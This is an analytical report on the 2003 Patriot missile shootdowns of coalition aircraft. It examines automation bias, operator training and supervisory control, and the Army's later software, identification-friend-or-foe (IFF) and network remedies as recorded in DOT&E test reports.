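Hawley writes that in 1992, during a research project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss in Texas, he tried to persuade system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode. When he failed, he set out his argument in a paper but did not publish it. In 2004 he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A few days later, a technical specialist from the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the invasion.

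The version he and two colleagues published in 2005 cannot confirm this, because it discusses the 2003 war and cites research from after 1992. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) is much closer in time and reports on work done between October 1992 and September 1993. It names the same two dangers as the 2005 paper, loss of situational awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on) and decay of skill, and describes the first in almost the same words. The core of his argument therefore predates the shootdowns by about a decade.

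Parts of the 1994 text fit the events of 2003 well. Hawley warned that an operator whom automation had left with a minor role might be slow to notice something abnormal and slow to choose a response. He also cited another researcher's observation that operators easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. He later gave this kind of confusion as one of two explanations for the order that launched the missiles at White's F/A-18.

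Other parts of Hawley's 1994 text fit less well with his 2017 account. The text does not mention fratricide or recommend that the Army stop using automatic mode. Its sharpest criticism of Patriot is of semi-automatic mode, in which, he wrote, operators made keyboard entries and threw switches that would be better left to the machine. He argued that this gave decision makers the impression that people had a meaningful role, when their participation might be only "perfunctory". The same objection applies to the view that requiring a human to press the button would have prevented the 2003 shootdowns.

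He wanted operators to be able to choose how much to hand over to the computer, and for which tracks. For instance, a crew might identify some or all tracks almost by hand, then let the computer carry out the engagement. He was careful not to promise too much. In a simulated air defence task that Adelman and colleagues reported in 1993, operators with an expert system had more time to spare on the highest-priority tracks than operators without one, but did worse on less critical tracks.

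Hawley's team was building a simulator to test such ideas. It finished the first of three prototypes in January 1993, but the contract ended for lack of money before the team could run its planned experiments. The report went only to a government technical archive.

### Which warnings deserve the most weight

People who say after a disaster that they predicted it are often sincere, but they give more weight to the predictions that came true. A paper that lists many ways automation can fail will look prophetic once one of them has happened, especially to an investigator who has just spent months on that failure. Hawley concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very poor at predicting when or how many.

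His memory also seems to slip on details. He wrote in 2017 that his project had ended in late 1992, but the contract behind the 1994 report was still running in September 1993, though he may have meant a different project. The 2005 paper refers to "fratricidal engagements" across the two wars, "particularly" in 2003, but in 2017 he described only close calls in 1991. None of this suggests bad faith. But he is the only source for the Safeguard conversation, the early guidance and the close calls, so they deserve less confidence than the false targets of 1991. An Army official acknowledged those in September 1992 and the Pentagon published its account in 2000, so hindsight about 2003 could not have influenced either.

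Hawley wrote his review of the old test reports after the shootdowns, so hindsight may have influenced it, but he was working from documents. His conclusion embarrassed his own profession.

| Evidence | Date | Published numbers | Who is known to have received it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studies against using automatic mode on aircraft | Late 1970s to 1984 | None | The Army, whose first guidance agreed with them |
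| Launches at false targets | January 1991 | 20 false targets; 22 or 24 missiles | Patriot units and the engineers who made repairs; the public from 1992 |
| Close calls with friendly aircraft | 1991 | None | Not stated |
| Hawley's unpublished paper | 1992 | None | Developers at Fort Bliss heard the argument; the Army's investigators read the paper in 2004 |
| Hawley's research report | 1994 | None, since the experiments never ran | A technical archive |
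| Misclassification in operational tests | Before 2003, otherwise undated | None | Developers; little or nothing reached crew training |
| Mode 4 failures in exercises | Before 2003, otherwise undated | None | Not stated |
| False tracks in Jordan | Shortly before the invasion | None | Not the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait |

Only the launches of 1991 come with a count, and no source describes any of these warnings reaching the crews that fired in 2003.

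### What was new in 2003

The mix of objects in the sky had changed since engineers designed Patriot, and much of that change had happened by 1991, when coalition aircraft also dominated the air. By 2003, friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. The main difference from 1991 was that Iraq fired fewer missiles. Patriot engaged real missiles nine times in 2003, about a fifth of the 47 Scuds in the congressional panel's count for 1991. The crowding of Patriot batteries was newer. The coalition drew up its own flight schedules and chose where its batteries went, so its planners could have foreseen both the air traffic and the crowding.

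The broad missile criteria that the Tornado met are better described as a setting nobody had adjusted for Iraq than as another sign of unfamiliar conditions. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Postol took the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, to be the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre. He put the Tornado at no more than about 0.8 times the speed of sound. If he was right about the speeds, the criteria accepted an object flying at less than half the speed of the missile it was supposed to be. The Army could have discovered this before the war by running recordings of ordinary landing approaches through the software.

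Patriot had shown this kind of failure before 2003. It had fired at false targets in combat and misclassified tracks in tests. As far as the public record shows, however, it had never killed a friendly airman. In 1991 that offered some reassurance, but only weakly, since two dozen missiles fired into empty sky were little evidence of what would happen if an aircraft were there.

The crews, however, first encountered the false tracks in Kuwait, just before the war. Even once they knew about them, that knowledge was hard to use. On 20 March 2003, Delta Battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war over Kuwait, and a soldier in its control station later told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

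## The Army's human-factors assessment of why crews trusted the system

Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss and headed the Army's air defence branch. By the spring of 2004, he had read the findings of the boards of inquiry and decided that human performance was part of the problem. "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" he asked in an email, describing a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom" followed by a minute of panic. Hawley's director at the Army Research Laboratory passed the email on to him, adding only three question marks.

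According to Hawley, Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where incidents like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of the engagements. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. The team briefed Vane in October 2004 and then wrote a series of reports on automation, design and training.

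This way of working suited Vane's question, but it limits what the results can prove. Vane had already described the faults he saw as a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and "absolute trust in automation", and a team that sets out to explain over-trust is likely to find it. The reports describe the people interviewed only as "knowledgeable personnel", who may or may not have included the crews that fired. The team also studied failures without a comparison group. Alpha Battery could have served as one, since it held its fire on White's companion and had presumably had much the same training. The assessment therefore better explains why mistakes of this kind were likely in 2003 than why these particular crews made them.

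### How crews came to trust the computer

The team's explanation starts with Patriot's designers, who practiced what the team called "undisciplined automation": they automated whatever they could and left the crew with the rest. Hawley found that developers paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train anyone for them. Each upgrade moved a little more of the work to the computer, and the Army never stopped to redefine the operator's job.

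The culture of the air defence branch made this worse. After the apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the branch taught crews to trust the system "without question". The Army's board of inquiry, in a classified report that Hawley quotes, criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that the conditions for the shootdowns existed before anyone fired the first missile. The crews were prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies and accept its recommendations without checking them.

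Psychologists often trace automation bias to experience. When a machine works well day after day, its operator finds that checking it never turns up a problem, and stops checking. Hawley describes this process in his 2017 account, but it can explain only part of what happened in Iraq. Patriot crews see hardly any enemy missiles in peacetime, so they have few chances to learn whether the computer labels them correctly. Most of their trust must have come from instructors and commanders. That kind of trust should be easier to correct than trust built on experience, since the Army could have told its crews about the misclassifications in its own operational tests.

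Over-trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a missile label and an unanswered IFF query, as it had been trained to. If Riggs's sources are right, the battalion that shot down White's F/A-18 had already seen many false missiles and no longer trusted the system without question. The misplaced trust in that case was mostly in the practice of keeping launchers on standby while the system was in automatic mode.

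### Boredom and the lost air picture

Vane's question was about vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event. People are bad at this, and Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to do it for long when nothing unusual is happening. But Patriot operators in a war zone typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). Such long shifts are difficult to train for because soldiers rarely monitor a screen for that long at home.

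Both crews in 2003, however, saw the symbol appear and responded quickly. In a classic vigilance failure, such as a guard failing to notice an intruder, they would have done nothing. They lacked situational awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divides into perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what they will do next. The crews perceived the track but did not know that it was a friendly aircraft on its way home, so they could not anticipate that it would level off. Hawley interprets Vane's minute of panic the same way, as a crew scrambling to work out what was happening after hours of passive monitoring.

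Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports on a 2003 Army briefing that gives a more specific reason for that gap. The Army's lessons-learned centre found that tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

A ballistic missile arrives fast and steeply, and friendly aircraft usually don't fly that way, so a crew that trains only against missiles never has to learn which aircraft are out, when they are due back or by what route. An operator who has been following two returning aircraft has a reason to doubt the label if one of them is suddenly marked as a missile. Without having followed them, the operator sees only a new missile. The published findings do not include whether the battery's screen showed the Tornado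 as an aircraft before it showed a missile, so this account of how the lost skill mattered that night remains a guess.

The briefing also recorded that exercises in south-west Asia had identified too few aircraft electronically, partly because transponders received so many interrogations that they jammed. This is another reason a friendly aircraft might fail to reply, and it becomes more common as more batteries send interrogations.

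The briefing urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". The Army uses "autonomous" for units cut off from headquarters, so the sentence may well be about such batteries, though Government Executive took it as advice against automatic mode. The article's account of the accidents also needs care, because it appeared before the investigations had reported and repeated a claim that the Tornado had strayed from its cleared route, which the British inquiry contradicted.

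### Eight months to a console

The Army board also criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of "high-level judgment". Instructors taught crews to fight air battles much as they taught them to set up the equipment, as a fixed series of steps. That works for raising an antenna mast, but in an air battle the right next step depends on what the track turns out to be.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes how a crew could pass such training and still be unprepared. Examiners marked each task separately against a standard, so a trainee could meet every standard and yet be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle as a whole. Crews and commanders then took the marks as proof of readiness. The report uses "experiosclerosis", a term from the researchers Klein and Pierce,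 for people so practised in a routine that they cannot leave it.

Automation made it harder for operators to learn to make engagement decisions themselves. On an older system, an operator could start with simple engagements done by hand and work up to difficult ones. Patriot's automatic mode either runs the engagement or doesn't, so a beginner who watches it gets little practice in making decisions. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, whose work the same report summarises, a computer that filters information before displaying it can also keep beginners from ever learning which cues matter.

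Then there was the time. The team compared American Patriot crews with two groups that do similar work.

| Job | Time to qualify | How that time is spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months | 19 weeks of courses, more than half on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
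| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Service as an assistant first, then officer training and a year of simulator work; failing a later exam ends alert duty |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

The American Patriot figures are estimates, drawn from conversations with experts, of the shortest path to operating a console, but the gap is still large. The report cites the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. At that pace, eight months provides about 1,700 hours.

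The comparison does not prove that longer training would have saved either aircraft. The report says that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic controllers necessarily have the right answer, and it gives no error rates for any of the groups. The controllers also have an advantage that Patriot crews cannot copy, because they handle real aircraft all day and soon find out when they have misjudged one. A Patriot officer could serve for years without engaging a real missile, so extra time in the job would bring little of the corrective feedback that, in the team's view, makes practice useful. Simulators can supply some of that feedback, but only for errors their designers know how to simulate, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks in Kuwait.

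According to Hawley, the branch tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions at both battery and battalion level, and routine reassignments moved them on before they became proficient. He describes Patriot units as "very turbulent places" for personnel. Some of that turbulence came from supporting two wars at once, so what his team saw in 2004 and afterwards may have been worse than conditions before the invasion.

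### When a crew adds nothing to the machine

Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". If the operators approve everything the computer proposes, the battery will fire at the same targets as it would with nobody in the control station, only a few seconds later.

His claim can be put more exactly. Let *a* be the chance that an operator approves an engagement when the track is a real missile, and *b* the chance that the operator approves it when the track is a friendly aircraft. Then

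odds that an approved target is a missile = odds before the operator looked × (*a* / *b*).

An operator who approves everything has *a* = *b* = 1 and does not change the odds the computer produced. Neither does any other operator with equal *a* and *b*, including one who distrusts the system and rejects half its alarms at random. The table applies this to the illustrative war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, in which an invented classification rule produced 8.91 real alarms and 4.1 false ones.

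| Operator | Missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Engagements that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves every alarm | 8.91 | 4.10 | 68% |
| Rejects half of all alarms at random | 4.46 | 2.05 | 68% |
| Approves 95% of real alarms and 20% of false ones | 8.46 | 0.82 | 91% |

An operator who rejects half the alarms at random halves the number of friendly aircraft shot down but also lets half the missiles through, the same result as switching the battery off every other day. Supervision improves the choice of targets only when the operator has some way to tell correct alarms from false ones.

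Systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement meant to guarantee human supervision, but according to Hawley nobody had ever clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials and developers considered the requirement met as long as there was "a warm body" at the control station. The one statute he cites required an "affirmative human decision" before certain defences could fire, but it dealt with strategic systems that attack ballistic missiles early in their flight, whereas Patriot intercepts short-range missiles near the end of theirs.

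Hawley's own team had tried to fill the gap with a 2006 report, which defined positive human control as a firing decision that rests on "conscious problem solving and discernment" rather than uncritical acceptance of what the system recommends. This is closer to what most people would want from a supervisor, but hard to enforce because it depends on what goes on in the operator's head. The Tornado shootdown shows the difficulty. The Patriot crew checked the track by IFF, considered its rules and decided to fire, all within about a minute. An inspector could call that discernment or a drill that was always going to end in a launch. The F/A-18 engagement is easier to judge, because if nobody knowingly approved it, it failed any definition that requires a decision.

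### Experiments and interviews

The laboratory based its assessment on documents and events, so it relied on other people's experiments for its claims about how operators behave. The 2006 training report summarises several. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found in 2002 that people given a recommended decision checked the underlying information less carefully than people who had to reach the decision themselves. They also noted the irony that a more reliable aid does more harm when it finally fails, because its users have stopped expecting failure. Patriot's display gave crews a similar ready-made conclusion by putting a missile symbol on the track.

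Other results in the same summary suggest that the problem is manageable. Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder concluded in 2005 that people can work with an imperfect aid if someone warns them beforehand how and why it fails. They also found that an aid less than about 75 per cent reliable was worse than none. An earlier study by Lee and Moray indicated that operators who distrust an automated system will choose not to use it, although a Patriot crew cannot pick another system. Echo Battery came close to not using its system the day after White's death, when fifteen ballistic missiles appeared on its screen and its officers did nothing.

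These findings support the general mechanism, but Hawley and colleagues report them briefly, without participant numbers or, apart from the 75 per cent mark, effect sizes. That mark is difficult to apply to Patriot. Nine of its eleven American engagements were correct, or 82 per cent, which would put it just on the useful side. But if a battalion saw hundreds of false missiles and at most nine real ones, most of its missile symbols were wrong. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was a mistake.

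The conditions that mattered most in 2003 are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Experimenters need the aid to fail often enough to count the errors, so volunteers see failures within hours, whereas a failure might be the first in a Patriot crew's careers. Volunteers also do not believe that a missile is about to hit the room, lose at most a point for hesitating, and have not spent a year under commanders who reward speed. Most of these differences probably make real crews more inclined than volunteers to accept an alarm, although a soldier who knows that a mistake will kill someone has a stronger reason to check.

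In an Army-sponsored study, Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers (operators, trainers and evaluators) and gave each a set of cards naming eight problems of supervisory control. The soldiers ranked the problems by how badly each could damage a mission, and the researchers scored the worst as 8 and the least serious as 1.

| Problem | Mean score | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
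| Inability to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 | 6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 | 6 |
| Fixing on one piece of information | 4.8 | 5 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 | 4 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 | 4 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 | 2 |

Automation bias, the centre of the laboratory's diagnosis, ranked second from last. That doesn't refute the diagnosis. These soldiers served some 15 years after the shootdowns, and most said the Army had stressed the danger so heavily that they would not simply defer to the system. They may be right, but people who accept a computer's answers too readily don't usually notice it, so they may also be poor judges of their own behaviour. Hawley had made a similar complaint about questionnaires in the Army's tests. The warrant officers, the branch's technical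 specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others did, although the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

The soldiers' top choice is more informative. The researchers concluded from the interviews that operators accept bad recommendations largely because they don't know enough to question them. A soldier who does not know how a maintenance fault or an electronic disturbance affects the radar has no reason to doubt the symbol it produces. On this view, telling a crew to be sceptical will achieve little unless someone also explains what to be sceptical about. The US Army air defence school similarly found in 2003 that soldiers knew very little about the data tables behind Patriot's behaviour. Yet operators in 2019 still said they had learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, mostly while deployed.

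Losing track of the mode, the mistake Hawley suspects in the F/A-18 case, ranked in the middle. Some soldiers dismissed it because their training covered it, while others ranked it high because it could lead to fratricide.

### Whether more operator control would have helped

In 2004 the laboratory and the Defense Science Board gave similar advice. The board wanted a "man-in-the-loop" approach, and Hawley's team wanted soldiers to be the ultimate decision makers whenever Patriot fired. Both groups had studied the same accidents and had access to the official investigations, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate lines of evidence would be.

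By 2017, Hawley had grown more doubtful. He wrote that people are "very poor" at supervisory control and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job. He still accepted automation against large salvos. He considers checking every missile in such an attack an error too, the opposite of over-trust, because it denies the system the autonomy it needs. He places Patriot on what Norman calls the "dangerous middle ground", where the system still needs supervision that people cannot reliably provide.

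Hawley's pessimism about supervision is mainly about monitoring, in which a person watches a process that will go ahead unless someone stops it. It is compatible with requiring an operator to authorise each launch, because that changes the job. If the crew is then inattentive, the system doesn't fire, which is dangerous under missile attack but safe when many friendly aircraft are flying. The disagreement over authorisation is therefore partly about which kind of war to prepare for. Commanders can adjust the rule to the threat, requiring authorisation when missiles are few and relaxing the requirement when a salvo is likely.

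The Tornado shootdown suggests that requiring human authorisation is not enough. A member of the Patriot crew looked at the track, had up to a minute to think, and chose to fire. More human control would have changed little for the Tornado's crew, Main and Williams, unless it also changed what the Patriot crew knew.

Semi-automatic mode could have made more difference for White. The order to ready the launchers would have left time to check the track's speed and other details on the display before anyone approved a launch. That time might not have saved him, because headquarters had confirmed the track, and a false echo of the kind Postol proposed would also have looked right on the display. But Alpha's officers, who had more time after a similar order, looked at the data and held their fire.

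### What training could have given an isolated crew

The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, no Mode 1 codes and no direct line to battalion. Training could not have put a flight schedule on its screen. In the terms used above, training helps such a crew only if it separates *a* from *b*, and a general warning that the computer makes mistakes would lower both.

The crew had one useful piece of evidence that did not depend on IFF, the way the track moved. If Postol's speeds were right, the Tornado was flying far too slowly to be the anti-radiation missile it was labeled as, and an operator who knew how fast those missiles fly could have seen the mismatch in seconds. The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed also said that operators misidentify objects when they know too little about how different objects fly. Learning a few speeds does not take 31 months, but someone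 has to have thought of the problem first, and the Army had trained this crew on generic threats.

Training could also have taught crews how reliable their evidence was. The 2006 report, following Lee and See, recommends that operators learn how reliable the automation is, why it fails, and which situations cause it to fail. Before the invasion, that might have meant an hour's lesson on three facts: descending aircraft can match the criteria for a missile, the computer already counts a missing IFF reply when it labels a track, and Iraq is unlikely to get an aircraft close enough to fire an anti-radiation missile. Crews who knew this would have seen much more sense in waiting for the track to bend.

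Expertise of this sort would have mattered more before the engagement, when the crew had time to ask questions and somebody to answer them, than during it. A crew that understood how much it depended on one mode of IFF would have had reason to ask battalion by voice, in good time, for the missing codes or for narrower criteria. But a lieutenant with eight months' training might not have felt able to tell headquarters that the battery was unsafe, and that would have depended on the commanders as much as on the course.

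The Defense Science Board had recommended training crews for surprises. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) warn that adding the events of 2003 to the scenarios is not enough. Once crews have seen a Tornado mistaken for a missile a few times, they learn to recognize that case and it no longer surprises them. Crews need to treat the two shootdowns as examples of a larger class of failures, most of which nobody has seen yet. Hawley and Mares admit that this is difficult, because an operator has to stay somewhere between blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust of it.

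## The remedies adopted after 2003 and their test record

According to Hawley, after White's death the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from engaging anything, even in self-defence, unless its own controlling authority specifically approved the launch. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017. The Army's changes to software, training, IFF and communications took much longer, and the public evidence that they worked is patchy.

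### Asking the Air Force first

Under the new rule, a crew could not fire at an unidentified track without an answer from the Air Force. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have had about a minute to get that answer by radio through a neighbouring battery. It would almost certainly have run out of time, and so could not have fired. The Air Force was also better placed to identify the track, because it helped plan the coalition's flights and followed them with its own radar aircraft.

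The rule might not have saved White, because in automatic mode an order to ready the launchers fires a missile whether or not the person giving it has authority to shoot. To prevent such a launch, batteries also had to leave automatic mode or keep their launchers on standby. Hawley does not record whether they did.

The rule made missile defence much harder. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range Iraqi rocket, and Hawley thinks such timelines are often too short to ask permission. He writes that the decision in essence "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, which he attributes to luck. If the rule had applied from the first day, it would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but it might also have let through some of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged.

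Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but this is weak evidence for the rule. There were two shootdowns in the first 14 days of a 30-day campaign. At the same rate, about 2.3 more would be expected in the remaining 16 days, and the chance of seeing none by luck would be about 10 per cent. Other things had also changed. Echo Battery's restraint the day after White's death suggests that crews had grown wary. By Riggs's account, Echo still had authority to fire on its own that day, so either the Air Force had not yet given its order or the order had not reached the battery.

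Commanders could reduce the drawbacks of such a rule by approving some engagements in advance, such as those against anything faster than a friendly aircraft can fly. That speed threshold would have protected the Tornado, if Postol's speeds are right, but not White if the radar had produced a false object moving at a missile's speed.

### Software that still produced false tracks

The Army also tried to reduce wrong labels and false tracks. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, a 2004 account of the programme by the test office, DOT&E, reports that both the PAC-3's initial operational test and the war had revealed problems with Patriot. The Army responded with a series of upgrades. The software reached units in releases called Post-Deployment Builds (PDBs), four of which underwent operational tests between 2006 and 2017.

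PDB-8, the last of the four, was meant to improve combat identification and mitigate false tracks, among other aims, according to DOT&E's *PAC-3*. The Army was therefore still working on false tracks more than a decade after crews had reported them in Kuwait. DOT&E judged PDB-8 at least as effective as its predecessor, but put the details in a classified report of April 2018. The unclassified version does not give the number of false tracks that remained or how often the software labelled an aircraft as a missile.

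The Army's testing also limited what anyone could learn about Patriot's danger to friendly aircraft. In 2005 DOT&E recommended testing Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, about the closest peacetime equivalent to the traffic over Kuwait. The Army had still not satisfied that recommendation in 2013, when DOT&E listed it again.

The alternative was to feed simulated targets into real Patriot equipment. The Army had only one simulator that could do this in 2006, according to DOT&E's *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, so it could test only one battery at a time. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* records that the test of PDB-6.5 in 2009 and 2010 was the first operational test to link two simulators and send a combined picture from two batteries to a battalion command post. The same arrangement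 was behind White's death, more than six years before the Army could simulate it in an operational test.

The simulators did not model IFF either. DOT&E asked for IFF modeling in 2006 and was still asking in 2012. The request is not on its 2013 list of open recommendations, presumably because the Army had dealt with it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had authority to fire because Patriot had to defend against anti-radiation missiles, but testing of that defence also had gaps. The Army's test plan required a flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile. By 2006 the Army had not held one, because a suitable target obtained through the Navy had gone to a higher-priority project. It scheduled a test for December 2007. In 2010 DOT&E could not determine how well Patriot would perform against these missiles, because there were no data on whether its interceptors would destroy them,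 and in 2013 it was still recommending a flight test. Firing immediately is worth the risk to a friendly aircraft only if the shot is likely to stop a real missile, and the Army had not shown that it was.

### Extra checks and a new kind of training

Hawley thinks the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught operators how to query the system so they could confirm or reject its classification of a track.

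He does not explain who provides the additional oversight or what information they have. A second officer looking at the same Patriot data can repeat the first officer's mistake, as the command post did on 2 April. New procedures can also make a battery less effective. Before the test of PDB-7 in 2012 and 2013, the Army did not thoroughly try out the procedures that crews would use with it. DOT&E concluded that the procedures for some threats had reduced the system's performance.

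Training did not get much longer. Hawley describes most of the changes as additions to older courses and says operators still moved on before they became proficient. DOT&E's findings on the crews support him. The first finding, on PDB-6, comes from *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, its account of the programme in 2007.

| Software | Operational test | What DOT&E found about the crews |
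| --- | --- | --- |
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to February 2007 | More work for some operators; some tasks needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system had become too complex for the operators' abilities and training |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-8 | Ended November 2017 | Long-standing shortfalls in training continued, and there were new problems in how the equipment suited its users |

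The PDB-7 result may make crews look worse than they usually were, because the Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. But DOT&E had reached similar conclusions in both earlier tests, and units in the field lose experienced people too. The new problems with PDB-8 are more surprising, since better displays were supposed to be part of the remedy. DOT&E's only recommendation after that test was to fix these problems. In 2019, according to CSIS, the Army began to deploy a control station with upgraded consoles. It is unclear whether these solved the problems DOT&E had found.

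Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events went "off-script" and operators faced something they had not seen or trained for. He gives no dates or numbers, and does not say whether the crews engaged friendly aircraft or only misidentified them. He worked on the system for decades and was in a good position to know, but he is the only public source for the claim.

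The PDB-8 test ended ten months after he published. Its results fit his account of the training, but the unclassified report mentions no mistaken engagements, so it neither supports nor contradicts his main point. The earlier reports have the same gap, though they describe flight tests in detail, such as the five in fiscal year 2013 in which Patriot intercepted four ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles. Tests with only hostile targets can show whether Patriot hits what it fires at, but not whether a crew would spare a friendly aircraft.

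The tests also gave crews more warning than they would get in war. During a flight test in August 2012, a mistake by the organisers let the crews hear the range's radio network as the targets launched. DOT&E did not know whether this had affected the result. It asked the Army to launch targets unannounced within a long window, but the Army had not done so by 2013 either. A crew that knows a missile is coming does not need the sustained vigilance that General Vane worried about, and has little reason to doubt a missile symbol when it appears.

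The soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed seem to have absorbed the warnings about over-trust. But the problem they ranked highest, incomplete understanding of Patriot, is close to what DOT&E had been reporting since 2007.

### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The services replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. PDB-8 was meant to improve Patriot's ability to interrogate aircraft in Mode 5, and the 2019 control station also has improved IFF. DOT&E has not published how often friendly aircraft respond to Patriot in Mode 5, so the improvement over Mode 4 is hard to judge.

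A better IFF mode reduces failures caused by weak signals or faulty codes, but it cannot help an aircraft whose transponder has no power, the most likely fault aboard the Tornado. The RAF had to fix that problem, and it planned to fit all its Tornado GR4s with a new system called Successor IFF by mid-2007, with the first 40 aircraft finished in 2004 (FlightGlobal, 2004). The article does not mention whether the new installation would warn the crew of every kind of failure, as the head of Strike Command had recommended. Without such warnings, a crew could still fly home unaware that their transponder was not working.

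A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was so generic that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". As long as that was true, an aircraft whose transponder had failed was still in danger, however good the IFF mode was.

### Connecting radars and launchers

The most ambitious remedy is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that shows a crew more than its own radar detects. The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS, Patriot's planned successor, and ended its part in the development in 2013. The Army developed IBCS instead. It connects Patriot's radars and launchers with Sentinel air-surveillance radars through control centres where soldiers watch the combined picture and direct engagements. A launcher can use targeting data from a radar outside its own battery.

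Data from another radar could address both shootdowns. If two Patriot radars had interfered with each other, as Postol suggested, a Sentinel should not have detected the same false missile, because it works in a different frequency band. In the Tornado's case, another radar might have tracked the aircraft from farther out, before its descent began to resemble a missile's flight. A crew could then have seen that the "missile" had been flying as an aircraft for some time.

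The network helps only if its equipment has arrived and works. A battery still waiting for IBCS would be as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado. More data can also burden a crew. According to FlightGlobal, the Patriot crew was already monitoring up to 50 tracks when it fired at the Tornado. The network must match reports of the same object correctly, or it will add duplicates and spread wrong labels from one battery to another.

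Connections between Patriot and other systems had improved before IBCS arrived. DOT&E found them markedly better in the PDB-6 test than in the last such demonstration in 2002, though some problems remained. PDB-7 did less well in ground tests, where Patriot sometimes failed to transmit messages properly and batteries had trouble combining their bearings to locate a target. In February 2020, two Patriot interceptors were fired using track data from THAAD, a longer-range missile defence system, but missed because a software error kept their seekers from starting to search. CSIS lists a successful repeat of the test that October.

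In December 2019, according to CSIS, the Army used IBCS to intercept two cruise missile targets with PAC-2 missiles. The network's initial operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* records three missile flight tests and a period of sustained operations with live aircraft, which is closer to the conditions of 2003 than a flight test alone. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in April 2023. DOT&E's findings on effectiveness and the deficiencies it wanted the Army to correct are classified. A year later, DOT&E reported that its evaluation had not changed and that the Army still had to demonstrate the corrections.

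Faults in the simulation tools meant to supply realistic threats delayed the start of a follow-on test until June 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that testing was expected to end in early 2026, with another classified assessment to follow, and that the remaining simulation problems could limit the assessment's conclusions. As part of this test, soldiers using IBCS intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles on 2 October 2025, the Army told Sherman (2025), in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*. The test was supposed to inform the decision to field the system in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. But the manufacturer, in a statement carried by EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025), said production hardware was already on its way to both regions that October.

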